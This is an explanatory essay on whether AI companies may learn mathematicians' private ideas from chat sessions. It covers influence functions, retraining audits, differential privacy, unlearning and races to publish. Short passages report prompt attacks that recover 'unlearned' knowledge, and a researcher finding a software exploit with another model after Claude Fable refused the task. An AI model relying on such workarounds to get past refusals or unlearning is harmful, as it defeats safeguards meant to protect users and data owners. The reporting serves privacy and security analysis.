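Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples contributed to an output. The ideal method is to remove one example, retrain the model and measure how much less probable the output becomes. Doing this for a whole training set would require training a new model for each example.

Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. For a training text z and an output q, such as the key paragraph of a proof, the score is

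influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text. ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each of the model's weights, and H is the rate at which ∇L changes with the weights, near their current values. Roughly, the score is high if training on z changes the weights in a way that also makes q more probable.

*Influcoder* (2026) notes that influence methods need a separate loss gradient (∇L) for every training example. Because this takes so much computation, *Influcoder* and similar projects look for shortcuts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains one copy of the model to be slightly more likely to produce the output and another to be slightly less likely, then ranks the training texts by how differently the two copies predict them. Either way, the investigator needs the model's weights and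 the training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences from which a model learned a fact. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those mentioning both Paris and France. For facts that a model knew only when it had trained on those sentences, they checked whether influence functions picked the sentences out.

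The results for facts were poor. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind for one collection of texts, and 26% for Wikipedia. With one leading method, about two-thirds of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two names. Results for grammar were mixed. Influence functions reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for words like "himself", where an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors like these could lead to unwarranted blame.

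Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used the model's gradients (the ∇L above) or its internal states, and others compared the meanings or words of texts. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. These predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods were of the same type. For most pairs of different types, accuracy was below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

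Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The mathematician's expert could present a method that ranks her draft near the top, and the company's expert one that doesn't. Both sides should therefore agree on the method before anyone runs it. Even then, a high score justifies a closer look at a conversation but doesn't prove that it mattered, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

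### Training the model again without the draft

Retraining directly addresses the disputed question of whether the model would have found the proof without her sessions. The two-copy comparison for conversation data as a whole would also work here if the second copy's training data excluded only her sessions and anything derived from them.

A model retrained without the draft may well produce the same result, even if the original model did learn it from the draft. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model correctly answered questions about roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The copy trained without the supporting sentences still got roughly 400 of them right. It may have worked some out from related text or guessed correctly on the multiple-choice test, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Similarly, a model trained without a draft could still produce its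 theorem if the main ideas are already in print.

Each copy would need more than one run, because chance affects both the training and the search for a proof. Suppose each copy makes ten attempts, and the original succeeds three times while the new one never does. Even if her data made no difference, all three successes would come from the original about one time in ten. Twenty attempts on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $130 million at OpenAI's public prices. A cheaper test would be to count how often each copy tries the disputed step on smaller problems.

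If her sessions were used only in post-training, the company could make the training itself cheaper by starting from a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeating only the later stages.

### What courts have made companies hand over

Copyright cases show that outsiders can inspect an AI company's data when a judge requires it. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on computers it controlled, and by November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching. The lawyers then told the court in a letter that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one of the computers. The engineers recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or the file names, so the lawyers couldn't rely on it to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate.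 OpenAI blamed a configuration change the newspapers had asked for.

Chat logs can also be obtained through a lawsuit. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The newspapers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and a random sample suits that purpose. It would suit the mathematician badly, because a sample of one conversation in 1,000, for example, would probably miss all 300 of hers. She would need a search for her own sessions, then one for the same text in the training sets. Newspaper articles are also easier to find in training data than a lemma, because an article has a fixed published text to search for.

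Regulators can also investigate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partner regulators examined how OpenAI gathered personal information for training from public websites and licensed datasets, and found that the initial collection was too broad. That inquiry covered whole categories of data, whereas a dispute over a theorem may depend on a single conversation.

### An audit that would settle a dispute

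An audit has to begin by preserving evidence, because models and datasets keep changing. OpenAI's model was still in training when the company announced its Navier–Stokes proof. A version trained a month later might have learned the method from the published papers.

| What the company should preserve | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Every model version that the agents used | How the model behaved before anyone published the result |
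| Dated manifests, which list every file in each training set and the source of any rewritten example | Whether the sessions, or exercises made from them, went into training |
| The history of each user's account type, privacy settings and feedback clicks | Whether the company had permission to train on the sessions |
| Access logs for stored conversations | Whether staff or agents opened the sessions |
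| All prompts, all agents' messages and the stored copy of the internet | Where the key step first appeared, and what the agents had read by then |

The manifests should include digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and the company should deposit these codes with a third party at the time of training. Otherwise outsiders would have to trust that nobody had edited the manifests after the dispute began. Thom switched off the training setting on 29 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI announced its result, so an examiner would also need to know which of his earlier chats the company had already copied into a training set.

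Both sides would then choose an independent examiner, who could see the private drafts and the company's data but publish neither. The examiner would need experts in the mathematics and in machine learning, and shouldn't be a rival laboratory. Before seeing the company's records, the examiner would list the distinctive steps, constants and errors in the drafts and decide how to search the records and attribute the result, so that no one could find a coincidence and then decide it was important.

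The examiner should start with the checks that take the least work. If the manifests are complete and none of the sessions or their derivatives went into training, the examiner can skip retraining and turn to the access logs and the agents' messages. If the sessions did go in, the messages matter even more. They might show an agent taking the key step from a published paper and improving it over hundreds of attempts, or they might show the step appearing fully formed in the first hour. A sudden appearance would justify retraining, though it wouldn't prove leakage, since strong models can also produce good ideas independently. The examiner could learn from the prompts alone whether a person had suggested the method, but not what the model had learned in training.

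Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. Researchers can keep dated copies of their drafts, export their chats, record their privacy settings and plant canaries. Mathematicians can compare the finished proofs, preferably without knowing which one came from the accused company.

Outsiders can also replace some of the invented numbers with measurements. They could give the published papers to a model whose downloadable weights were released before the project began, and have it attempt the problem or an easier version many times. If it chose the disputed method in 30 of 100 attempts, the match could make leakage at most about 3.3 times as likely as it seemed before. If it never chose the method in 1,000 attempts, the match would deserve much more attention, although a weaker model might miss a method that a stronger one would find.

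## Training methods that limit what one conversation can teach

It is hard to prove after the fact that a model used somebody's draft, so it would be better to prevent that use during training. Developers can try several methods, but some only stop a model from repeating the mathematician's words and would still let it use her lemma.

| Safeguard | Effect on repeated wording | Effect on idea leakage |
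|---|---|---|
| Excluding research conversations | Stops it | Stops it |
| Removing duplicates | Makes it much rarer | Small, because restatements remain |
| Filtering out personal details | Removes only those details | None |
| Testing with canaries before release | Detects it | Detects it only if the test checks whether the model uses an idea |
| Blocking repeated text at output | Stops close copies | None |
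| Unlearning | Hides it, often reversibly | Uncertain |
| Differential privacy for each text | Limits it for text that occurs once | Limits it for an idea that occurs in one text |
| Differential privacy for each person or project | Limits it | Limits it |

None of these prevents look-up, because staff can open a stored conversation however the company trains its models.

### Leaving conversations out

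Excluding conversations from training is arguably the simplest solution. A model can't memorize or learn from a conversation left out of its training, provided the developer also leaves out any exercises written from it. Exclusion adds no noise to training, and customers can understand it without mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude business customers' conversations by default, so they have the systems to do it.

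AI developers have reasons not to exclude all users' conversations from training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that public text is running out, and that contractors paid to talk to an assistant are more articulate and censor themselves more than real users. Developers would find it especially hard to buy a working mathematician's failed attempts at a proof.

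An opt-out also fails when people forget to use it. Suppose four coauthors discuss a proof with a chatbot on personal accounts, and each independently has a 90% chance of having turned training off. The chance that all four did is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so roughly a third of such projects would have at least one account open to training.

Instead of relying on users, a developer could have software exclude anything that looks like unpublished research from the training data. If the software missed a random 1% of sessions, about two of the 200 that mention the mathematician's lemma would get through, probably too few to teach a model the lemma. Real errors would be less evenly spread. The software might recognise polished drafts but miss nearly all the sessions of someone who writes in fragments. It would also have to distinguish research from homework, and a developer who excluded doubtful cases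 would lose a lot of homework that is useful for training.

### Duplicates, tests and output filters

Removing duplicates should prevent most verbatim leakage, since models rarely reproduce passages that occur only once. But developers sometimes add repetition on purpose. Google drew more heavily on better sources for its model VaultGemma and included some documents up to seven times, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). A company that valued expert mathematics could remove 49 of a mathematician's 50 drafts as duplicates and then repeat the one it kept. Removing duplicates also does little to stop ideas from leaking, because 200 different sessions about one lemma are not copies of each other.

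A developer could measure leakage before release by planting canaries, such as invented lemmas, in the training data. It could then delay the release if the model had memorized the lemmas or used them on problems they help solve.

An output filter compares each reply with the training data and blocks long matches. It takes little compute and works on a model that has already been trained, but a proof with renamed variables could get past it. A filter can also reveal information. If a stranger guesses a sentence from a researcher's draft and the chatbot refuses to repeat it, the stranger may conclude that the sentence is in the training data.

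### Unlearning

If the mathematician discovers that a company has already trained on her sessions, the company could retrain the model without them. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it to give its old answers a low probability.

Existing unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge without erasing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an attack that recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen text to the prompt. It also describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten material after a little further training on harmless, related text. Companies keep training their models, and new papers in the mathematician's field would be text of this kind.

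Newer methods still have this weakness. In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, an AI judge scored the method in *BLADE* (2026) well ahead of seven others. But its performance also suffered after the unlearned model was trained on the forgotten data for one more pass. A stranger would need her draft to retrain the model this way, but the company could do it by accident if a later dataset included another copy.

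According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training easily reverses unlearning because unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, roughly the directions in which its internal numbers vary most. A method that targets the minor components resisted further training considerably better. Unlearning may therefore improve, but for now it is a poor substitute for keeping the data out of training.

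### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one unit of data. Let M be a training process that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

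The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Ponomareva and colleagues consider protection reasonable when ε is below ten and strong when it is below one. They note that δ is often smaller than one divided by the number of units.

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so ignoring δ, adding one unit of data can't make any outcome more than about 7.4 times as likely. Outcomes include anything people later do with the model. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents had a 1% chance of trying the right change of variables, and training on a researcher's conversations raised it to 63%. If those conversations together counted as one unit, private training at this ε would keep the chance below about 7.4%. The bound doesn't depend on wording, so it covers ideas as well as copied text.

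The same limit applies to evidence of a leak. No test of the model could give a result more than 7.4 times as likely if the company had trained on the unit as if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the company had trained on it could not raise that estimate above about 7% by examining the model.

### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each text in a batch, meaning the direction in which to change the weights so that the model predicts that text better. It then moves the weights according to the average. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the private version, which runs as follows:

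1. Draw a random batch of B texts and calculate the gradient gᵢ of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise.
4. Change the weights according to the noisy average.

The noisy average is

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient and the noise has a typical size of σC for each weight. Each repetition uses up some privacy. A program called an accountant calculates the total from σ, the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of steps. In practice, developers choose the budget first and use the accountant to find how much noise they need.

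Clipping limits the size of each text's gradient to at most C in each training step, and the added noise makes a contribution of that size hard to detect. A surprising text tends to have a large gradient, so clipping is likely to reduce the influence of an unexpected lemma more than that of a familiar one. The model can still learn patterns that many texts share, because the texts' gradients add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

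### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as the earlier Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee was ε = 2, with δ about 10⁻¹⁰, and covered individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 words.

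Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences so that the noise would be small relative to the signal. With σ at 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise in one step has a total length of about 19,000C. Dividing by 518,000 reduces that to 0.04C, while the average signal could reach C if every text pushed the weights in the same direction. In a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be about 19 times the strongest possible signal.

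To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed 10% of the text to differ. But on capability tests, the model scored well below Google's ordinary model of the same size and closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2, 1.5B |
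|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison on this point because it includes a version of Gemma 2 trained on the same data as VaultGemma. The researchers asked the models to write encyclopedia articles about AI and checked the claims. 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 49% of Gemma 2's, although that version of Gemma 2 is twice as large.

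Training larger private models would take a lot of computing. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best model size for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. Extra computing sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a looser privacy budget. VaultGemma still seems to be the largest published model of its kind. Sinha, McKenna and colleagues were still using it in their June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that the method works at production scale.

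To protect conversations, a company could pretrain a model normally on public text and use private training only for the stage that includes users' data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a model that completes programmers' code, a setting close to Codex.

### Why protecting each text is not enough

VaultGemma's memorization test missed the passages the model was most likely to have memorized. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested the model on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the larger Gemma 2 model. In one case, it produced the second half of a long code of effectively random characters from the first half, which it could hardly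 have done by reasoning.

This didn't break Google's guarantee, because the guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially can't supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. A model trained this way could therefore generally supply a lemma that comes up in 200 sessions.

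The mathematics shows how quickly the promise weakens. If a method is (ε, δ)-private for one unit, the standard guarantee for a group of k units replaces the two numbers with

kε  and  δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If ε is 2 for each sequence, a person with 30 sequences has an ε of 60. The limit on how much likelier her data can make an outcome rises from 7.4 times to e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times. No probability can exceed one, so a limit this large guarantees nothing useful. The second number also rises far above one, which alone would make the guarantee empty.

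With VaultGemma's settings, the second number passes one at 13 sequences, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The mathematician's 10,000-word draft is about 15 sequences long, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a single copy of the whole draft. An idea that appears in only one of those sequences would still have the original protection.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise way to do this calculation, deriving the exact guarantee for private gradient descent when each person contributes several texts. In their examples, for a fixed δ, the budget grew roughly in proportion to the number of texts, whereas it grew exponentially under the standard method. This solves the problem with δ, but a budget near 60 is still too large to be useful.

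Even when the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule out a leak, the noise may still prevent the model from learning the idea. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With privacy budgets of 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. But the facts came to only 580 short texts per pass, so the noise had far more effect than it would in batches of half a million.

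### Protecting a person or a project

Developers can fix this by treating everything a person contributes as one unit. In one version, the developer draws a random batch of users instead of texts, averages the gradients of each user's texts, and clips that average. The mathematician's 200 sessions together can then change the model no more in one step than a single session from another user could. With ε at 2, the 7.4-fold limit applies to her whole year of work.

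Heavy users gain most when training protects all of a person's messages together. In the collection of emails from the energy company Enron that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender wrote two messages and the busiest wrote 5,049. Protecting each message separately would have given the busiest sender the weakest protection, and the same applies to a researcher who uses a chatbot every day.

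How much private training worsens a model's predictions depends heavily on the data. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. On the Enron emails, with privacy protection applied to each sender, perplexity rose from 18.6 without protection to 28.3 at an ε of 8 and 33.4 at an ε of 1. On book summaries, with protection applied to each book, it rose only from 24.1 to 27.0 and 27.3 at the same two settings.

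Charles and colleagues ran larger tests on a model with 350 million parameters, including one on posts by 342,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Private fine-tuning always gave better results than no fine-tuning, so a developer can learn something useful from users even with this protection. Drawing batches of users usually worked best. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, caution that protecting users takes much more noise than protecting single texts, and the problem gets worse as models grow. The models tested were thousands of times smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unknown how much this protection would reduce performance at that scale.

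Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. OpenAI could meet that requirement if each person counted as a unit, since 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, but it would struggle to meet it if each university counted as one.

Research projects often have several authors, which weakens protection for each person. If four coauthors discuss the same lemma on separate accounts, the budget for the group rises from 2 to 8, and the limit rises from 7.4 times to about 3,000 times. Emails pose a similar problem because they may contain secrets of both the sender and the recipients. *It's My Data Too* (2025) addresses this by assigning each message to everyone involved. A company could do the same for projects if coauthors registered a shared workspace, but it wouldn't know if a referee had uploaded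 the coauthors' draft from an unrelated account.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe a way to avoid training the largest models with differential privacy. The developer instead uses differential privacy to train a separate model on the conversations, has that model write artificial conversations, and trains the main model on those by ordinary methods. The privacy guarantee also covers anything made from the artificial conversations. If the separate model is trained without differential privacy, there is no such guarantee, because it may copy text from real conversations.

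With either approach, the company would lose much of what makes an expert's sessions valuable. A model could still learn what thousands of mathematicians have in common, such as how they check an estimate or what they find wrong with a bad proof. It would learn little from an idea that only one of them has had. Researchers want this protection, but a company that hopes to learn from rare expertise has a reason to prefer opt-outs. A company could also combine the two by excluding people who opt out and limiting what the model learns from each remaining person, including a coauthor who forgot to opt out.

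## Rumours, races to publish and the rules proposed for them

A rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem can start a race even if no company trains on anyone's conversations. A company that hears the rumour may decide that an attempt is worth the money, get an idea of where to look and have a reason to hurry.

### Why a rumour can justify spending millions

Suppose a company values a solution at V, expects an attempt to cost c and thinks its chance of success is p. On average, the attempt pays for itself if

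p × V > c

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. To use an invented figure, suppose a solution is worth $50 million to the company in publicity and new customers.

| | Chance of success | Expected return | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rumour | 2% | $1 million | −$5.5 million |
| After the rumour | 30% | $15 million | +$8.5 million |

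The company breaks even at a 13% chance. The rumour would change its decision for any V between about $22 million and $325 million, so the exact value matters little.

A rumour must be fairly credible to raise the company's estimated chance of success from 2% to 30%. Suppose the company thinks there is a 4% chance that current methods can solve the problem and, if they can, a 50% chance that its own attempt would succeed, which gives the original 2%. To reach 30%, it has to become 60% confident that current methods are enough. By Bayes' rule, the rumour must be 36 times as likely to circulate if current methods are enough as it is if they aren't. A rumour only five times as likely would raise the chance of success to about 9%, and the attempt would still lose money on average.

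Mathematicians often hear rumours that somebody has solved a famous problem, and most are false, including the one that reached OpenAI. But OpenAI's other reason for the launch was the leap in its model's performance, which would have raised the 50% in this calculation as well. The company also didn't have to commit all the money at once, so the rumour had to justify only the first few days of spending.

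If the rumour also names the right method, a team that would otherwise split its agents equally among 20 approaches can put 20 times as much effort into that one for the same money.

A rumour that a rival will publish next week also gives a company a reason to spend heavily now, because a solution loses most of its publicity value once somebody else publishes. According to eChai Ventures, Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets and funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argues that the Navier–Stokes result was only a few months away on consumer hardware and an ordinary budget. If he is right, the main thing OpenAI gained by spending millions was getting the result first.

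A public paper can start a race in the same way. On 31 August 2026, the mathematician Julia Stadlmann posted a preprint about gaps between primes. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and she reduced the figure to 240. Within four days, according to a timeline by Tao, several AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements on social media.

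### The parallel with software flaws

Programmers met this problem slightly earlier. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. When maintainers learn of a security flaw, they normally discuss a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two. In one recent case, somebody was probing a website for the flaw about ten minutes after the maintainers shared a patch. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching the public code.

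He then tested how little information an attacker would need. He reported that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. He concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they handle security problems, because the usual quiet period no longer protects anyone.

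The parallel with mathematics is good but incomplete. In both cases a machine can easily check success, by running the exploit or by checking a proof in Lean, so agents can keep trying after thousands of failures. However, an attacker mostly learns from a security rumour where to look. Everyone already knew the exact statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, and the rumour mainly added the suggestion that someone could solve it. Patches also contain far more technical detail than most gossip, so the ten-minute response is weak evidence of how quickly someone could make use of a vague rumour. Madhavapeddy's own test is closer to the mathematical case.

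A model might reasonably refuse to look for a software flaw, because a leaked flaw can harm every user of the software. That reason doesn't apply to a mathematician's problem, since a correct theorem harms nobody directly.

### What mathematicians fear losing

Tao had been worrying about races before the dispute began. In early September he suggested that open problems from before the AI era had become something like a non-renewable resource. He compared them to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which some sensitive instruments need because later steel contains traces of fallout. On 3 September he gave Navier–Stokes as an example of a problem that AI might solve in a way that ruined it as a source of further advances.

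Fruitful problems in mathematics are scarce. They have to be difficult enough to require new ideas and close enough to existing methods for people to make progress. Anyone can ask for a particular far-off digit of π, but answering would probably teach nobody anything. Tao answered the objection that mathematics can't run out of problems by comparing mathematics to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean.

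The November proofs are some evidence against the fear that a quick AI solution exhausts a subject. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved blowup without a force, so OpenAI's result had left a valuable problem open in the same area. But they also used AI heavily, and their success is weak evidence about whether a graduate student could still learn the subject by working on its open questions.

Tao also worried about secrecy. After the OpenAI announcement, he wrote that even a rumour can trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten" a problem (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers might then stop sharing promising directions. Auffinger (2026) reported some early signs of this in *Open problems, open mathematics*. Colleagues had told him that they would no longer post papers on arXiv, the main preprint server, and trainees were rushing out papers because others could quickly carry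 out strategies already in print. He had begun advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. These are one professor's anecdotes, but they are consistent with the expected-value sum, since a sensible student would keep quiet about a hint worth millions to someone else.

Open collaborations are especially exposed because they publish their plans. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner discusses an earlier dispute over the startup Math Inc and a worst case that the philosopher Fenner Tanswell drew from it. In that scenario, people can no longer contribute to collective projects because rival companies' agents quickly finish any open project.

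### The Fields medallists' letter

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a letter signed by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao. The medallists argue that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians use them to develop understanding. In their view, companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also warn that ideas from AI won't become part of mathematics unless people choose to study and develop them.

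The letter doesn't mention private drafts or training on conversations, so its complaint would apply even if no data had leaked. It proposes no specific rules. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) notes that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier.

Over 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September, but some prominent mathematicians disagreed with parts of it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, accepted that mathematics faces a crisis. He objected to treating problem-solving as merely a means to understanding, since many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the criticism of AI companies but argued that mathematicians have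 not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. He also noted that the signatories, who complained about rushed announcements, admitted releasing their own letter in a hurry.

### The case for racing

Researchers raced each other to results long before AI. James Watson and Francis Crick hurried to find the structure of DNA in 1953 partly because Linus Pauling was working on it too. If a company can solve a problem this week, its defenders may reasonably ask why everyone should wait a year for someone with a better claim. Other people can use the result sooner, and a second team's proof can expose mistakes in the first. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind made a related argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He thinks mathematicians can work together to understand a machine's proof, as they have done with very long human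 ones, and that the medallists' objections "will not age well".

How much a race benefits everyone else depends on how much time it saves. If Gerko is right, OpenAI's effort brought the Navier–Stokes theorem forward by a few months. A few months matter little for a theorem with no immediate application, but would matter a great deal for a new antibiotic. The argument for speed is strongest in medicine and engineering, and weakest for the famous problems in pure mathematics that AI companies like to announce they have solved.

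Cohn (2026) writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that answers are hard to separate from understanding, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out which questions they need answered. A society that gets theorems sooner but trains fewer people who understand them might eventually ask worse questions. Nobody has measured whether this is happening.

### What being scooped costs

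The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how much losing a race to publish harms structural biologists. Researchers in that field deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which records the date of each deposit and normally keeps the structure private until they publish. The records therefore show when two teams independently finished the same structure before either made it public.

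In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication were 2.5% less likely to publish. Their papers were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations. The effect on careers was modest. Scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a considerably larger penalty, so researchers may race harder than the stakes justify.

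The penalty for finishing second could be larger in mathematics. A second measurement of a protein helps confirm the first, but a second proof by the same method adds little, especially if Lean has already checked the first. Losing to a company with thousands of agents may also differ from losing to another university team, because the company can go on to solve the next problem too.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied the quality of protein structures. They estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, and compared this with standard measures of how well the finished structure fitted the experimental data. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished their structures faster but did worse work. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first,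 which suggests that the competition itself caused much of the drop in quality.

Lean removes one part of this problem, since a proof it accepts is correct even if it was rushed. But it doesn't check whether the paper is readable or cites the right people. Buckmaster called his own rushed Euler paper AI slop, which fits Hill and Stein's finding well.

### Consent and attribution in the Leiden Declaration

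Mathematicians had already proposed some standards in June. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference in the Netherlands with about 60 participants. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, has endorsed it.

The working group recommends that nobody use material as training data without permission, and that publishing agreements let authors opt out. An opt-out protects authors less than a permission requirement does, because they have to notice it and act. The recommendation appears in a passage on licences and publishing, so it clearly covers papers but only arguably covers a draft that someone pastes into a chatbot.

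The section on attribution is more demanding. Because AI tools often fail to credit their sources, the working group asks mathematicians to search for the work that made a result possible, and to say in the paper if they can't establish where an idea came from. It also asks them to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources they used. The group wants collaborations with industry to meet at least the same standards. Under this advice, a company that announced "we cannot rule out" a contribution from a customer's data would also say so in the paper.

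The declaration cannot be enforced against companies, and the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. The group's advice can still influence journals, employers and funders, whose decisions matter more to academics than to an AI company.

### Six proposed rules

People have proposed various rules since September, and some have older equivalents in science, law and security. The table lists six.

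| Rule | Who must act | What it could prevent | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or delayed release | The laboratory and the other team | Losing credit by a few days; rushed papers | Start after hearing of the other team, then offer to share |
| Separating product data from research staff | The laboratory | Look-up by researchers or their agents | Pass on a tip in conversation |
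| Disclosing prompts and start dates | The laboratory | False claims of independence | Leave out early runs or spoken advice |
| No work on problems learned of through customers | The laboratory | Choosing targets from private conversations | Cite a rumour or a public list of problems |
| Problems reserved for people | Every laboratory and user | Automated solutions to problems useful for training or new ideas | Use another company's model or a downloadable one |
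| Rewarding insight over speed | Journals, employers, prize committees and the press | Part of the reward for racing | Seek publicity instead of academic credit |

Joint release has good precedents. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay describing natural selection, which Darwin had worked on privately for about 20 years. Darwin's friends arranged for work by both men to be read at one meeting of the Linnean Society, including older writings by Darwin that supported his claim. In June 2000, the public Human Genome Project and its commercial rival Celera announced their draft sequences together.

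In both cases, each side had begun before the other had anything to announce. If a laboratory starts because of a rumour and still gets half the credit, joint release encourages the race it was meant to prevent. OpenAI made its offer in September, after its agents had finished. A better rule would reserve shared credit for teams that could show they had started independently. Delaying publication by a month would also give authors time to write and cite properly, but Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a third party might hear of the result and solve the problem in the meantime.

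Law firms and banks often separate staff who hold one client's secrets from those who could exploit them. An AI company could do the same by denying its mathematics team access to stored conversations and letting an outside auditor check the logs. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) describes an "egregious conflict of interest" when a company competes with its own customers using models they can't buy. The separation would address much of this conflict, but it would have to cover training data too. Otherwise, a model trained on the conversations could pass ideas from them to the mathematics team even if no employee had read them.

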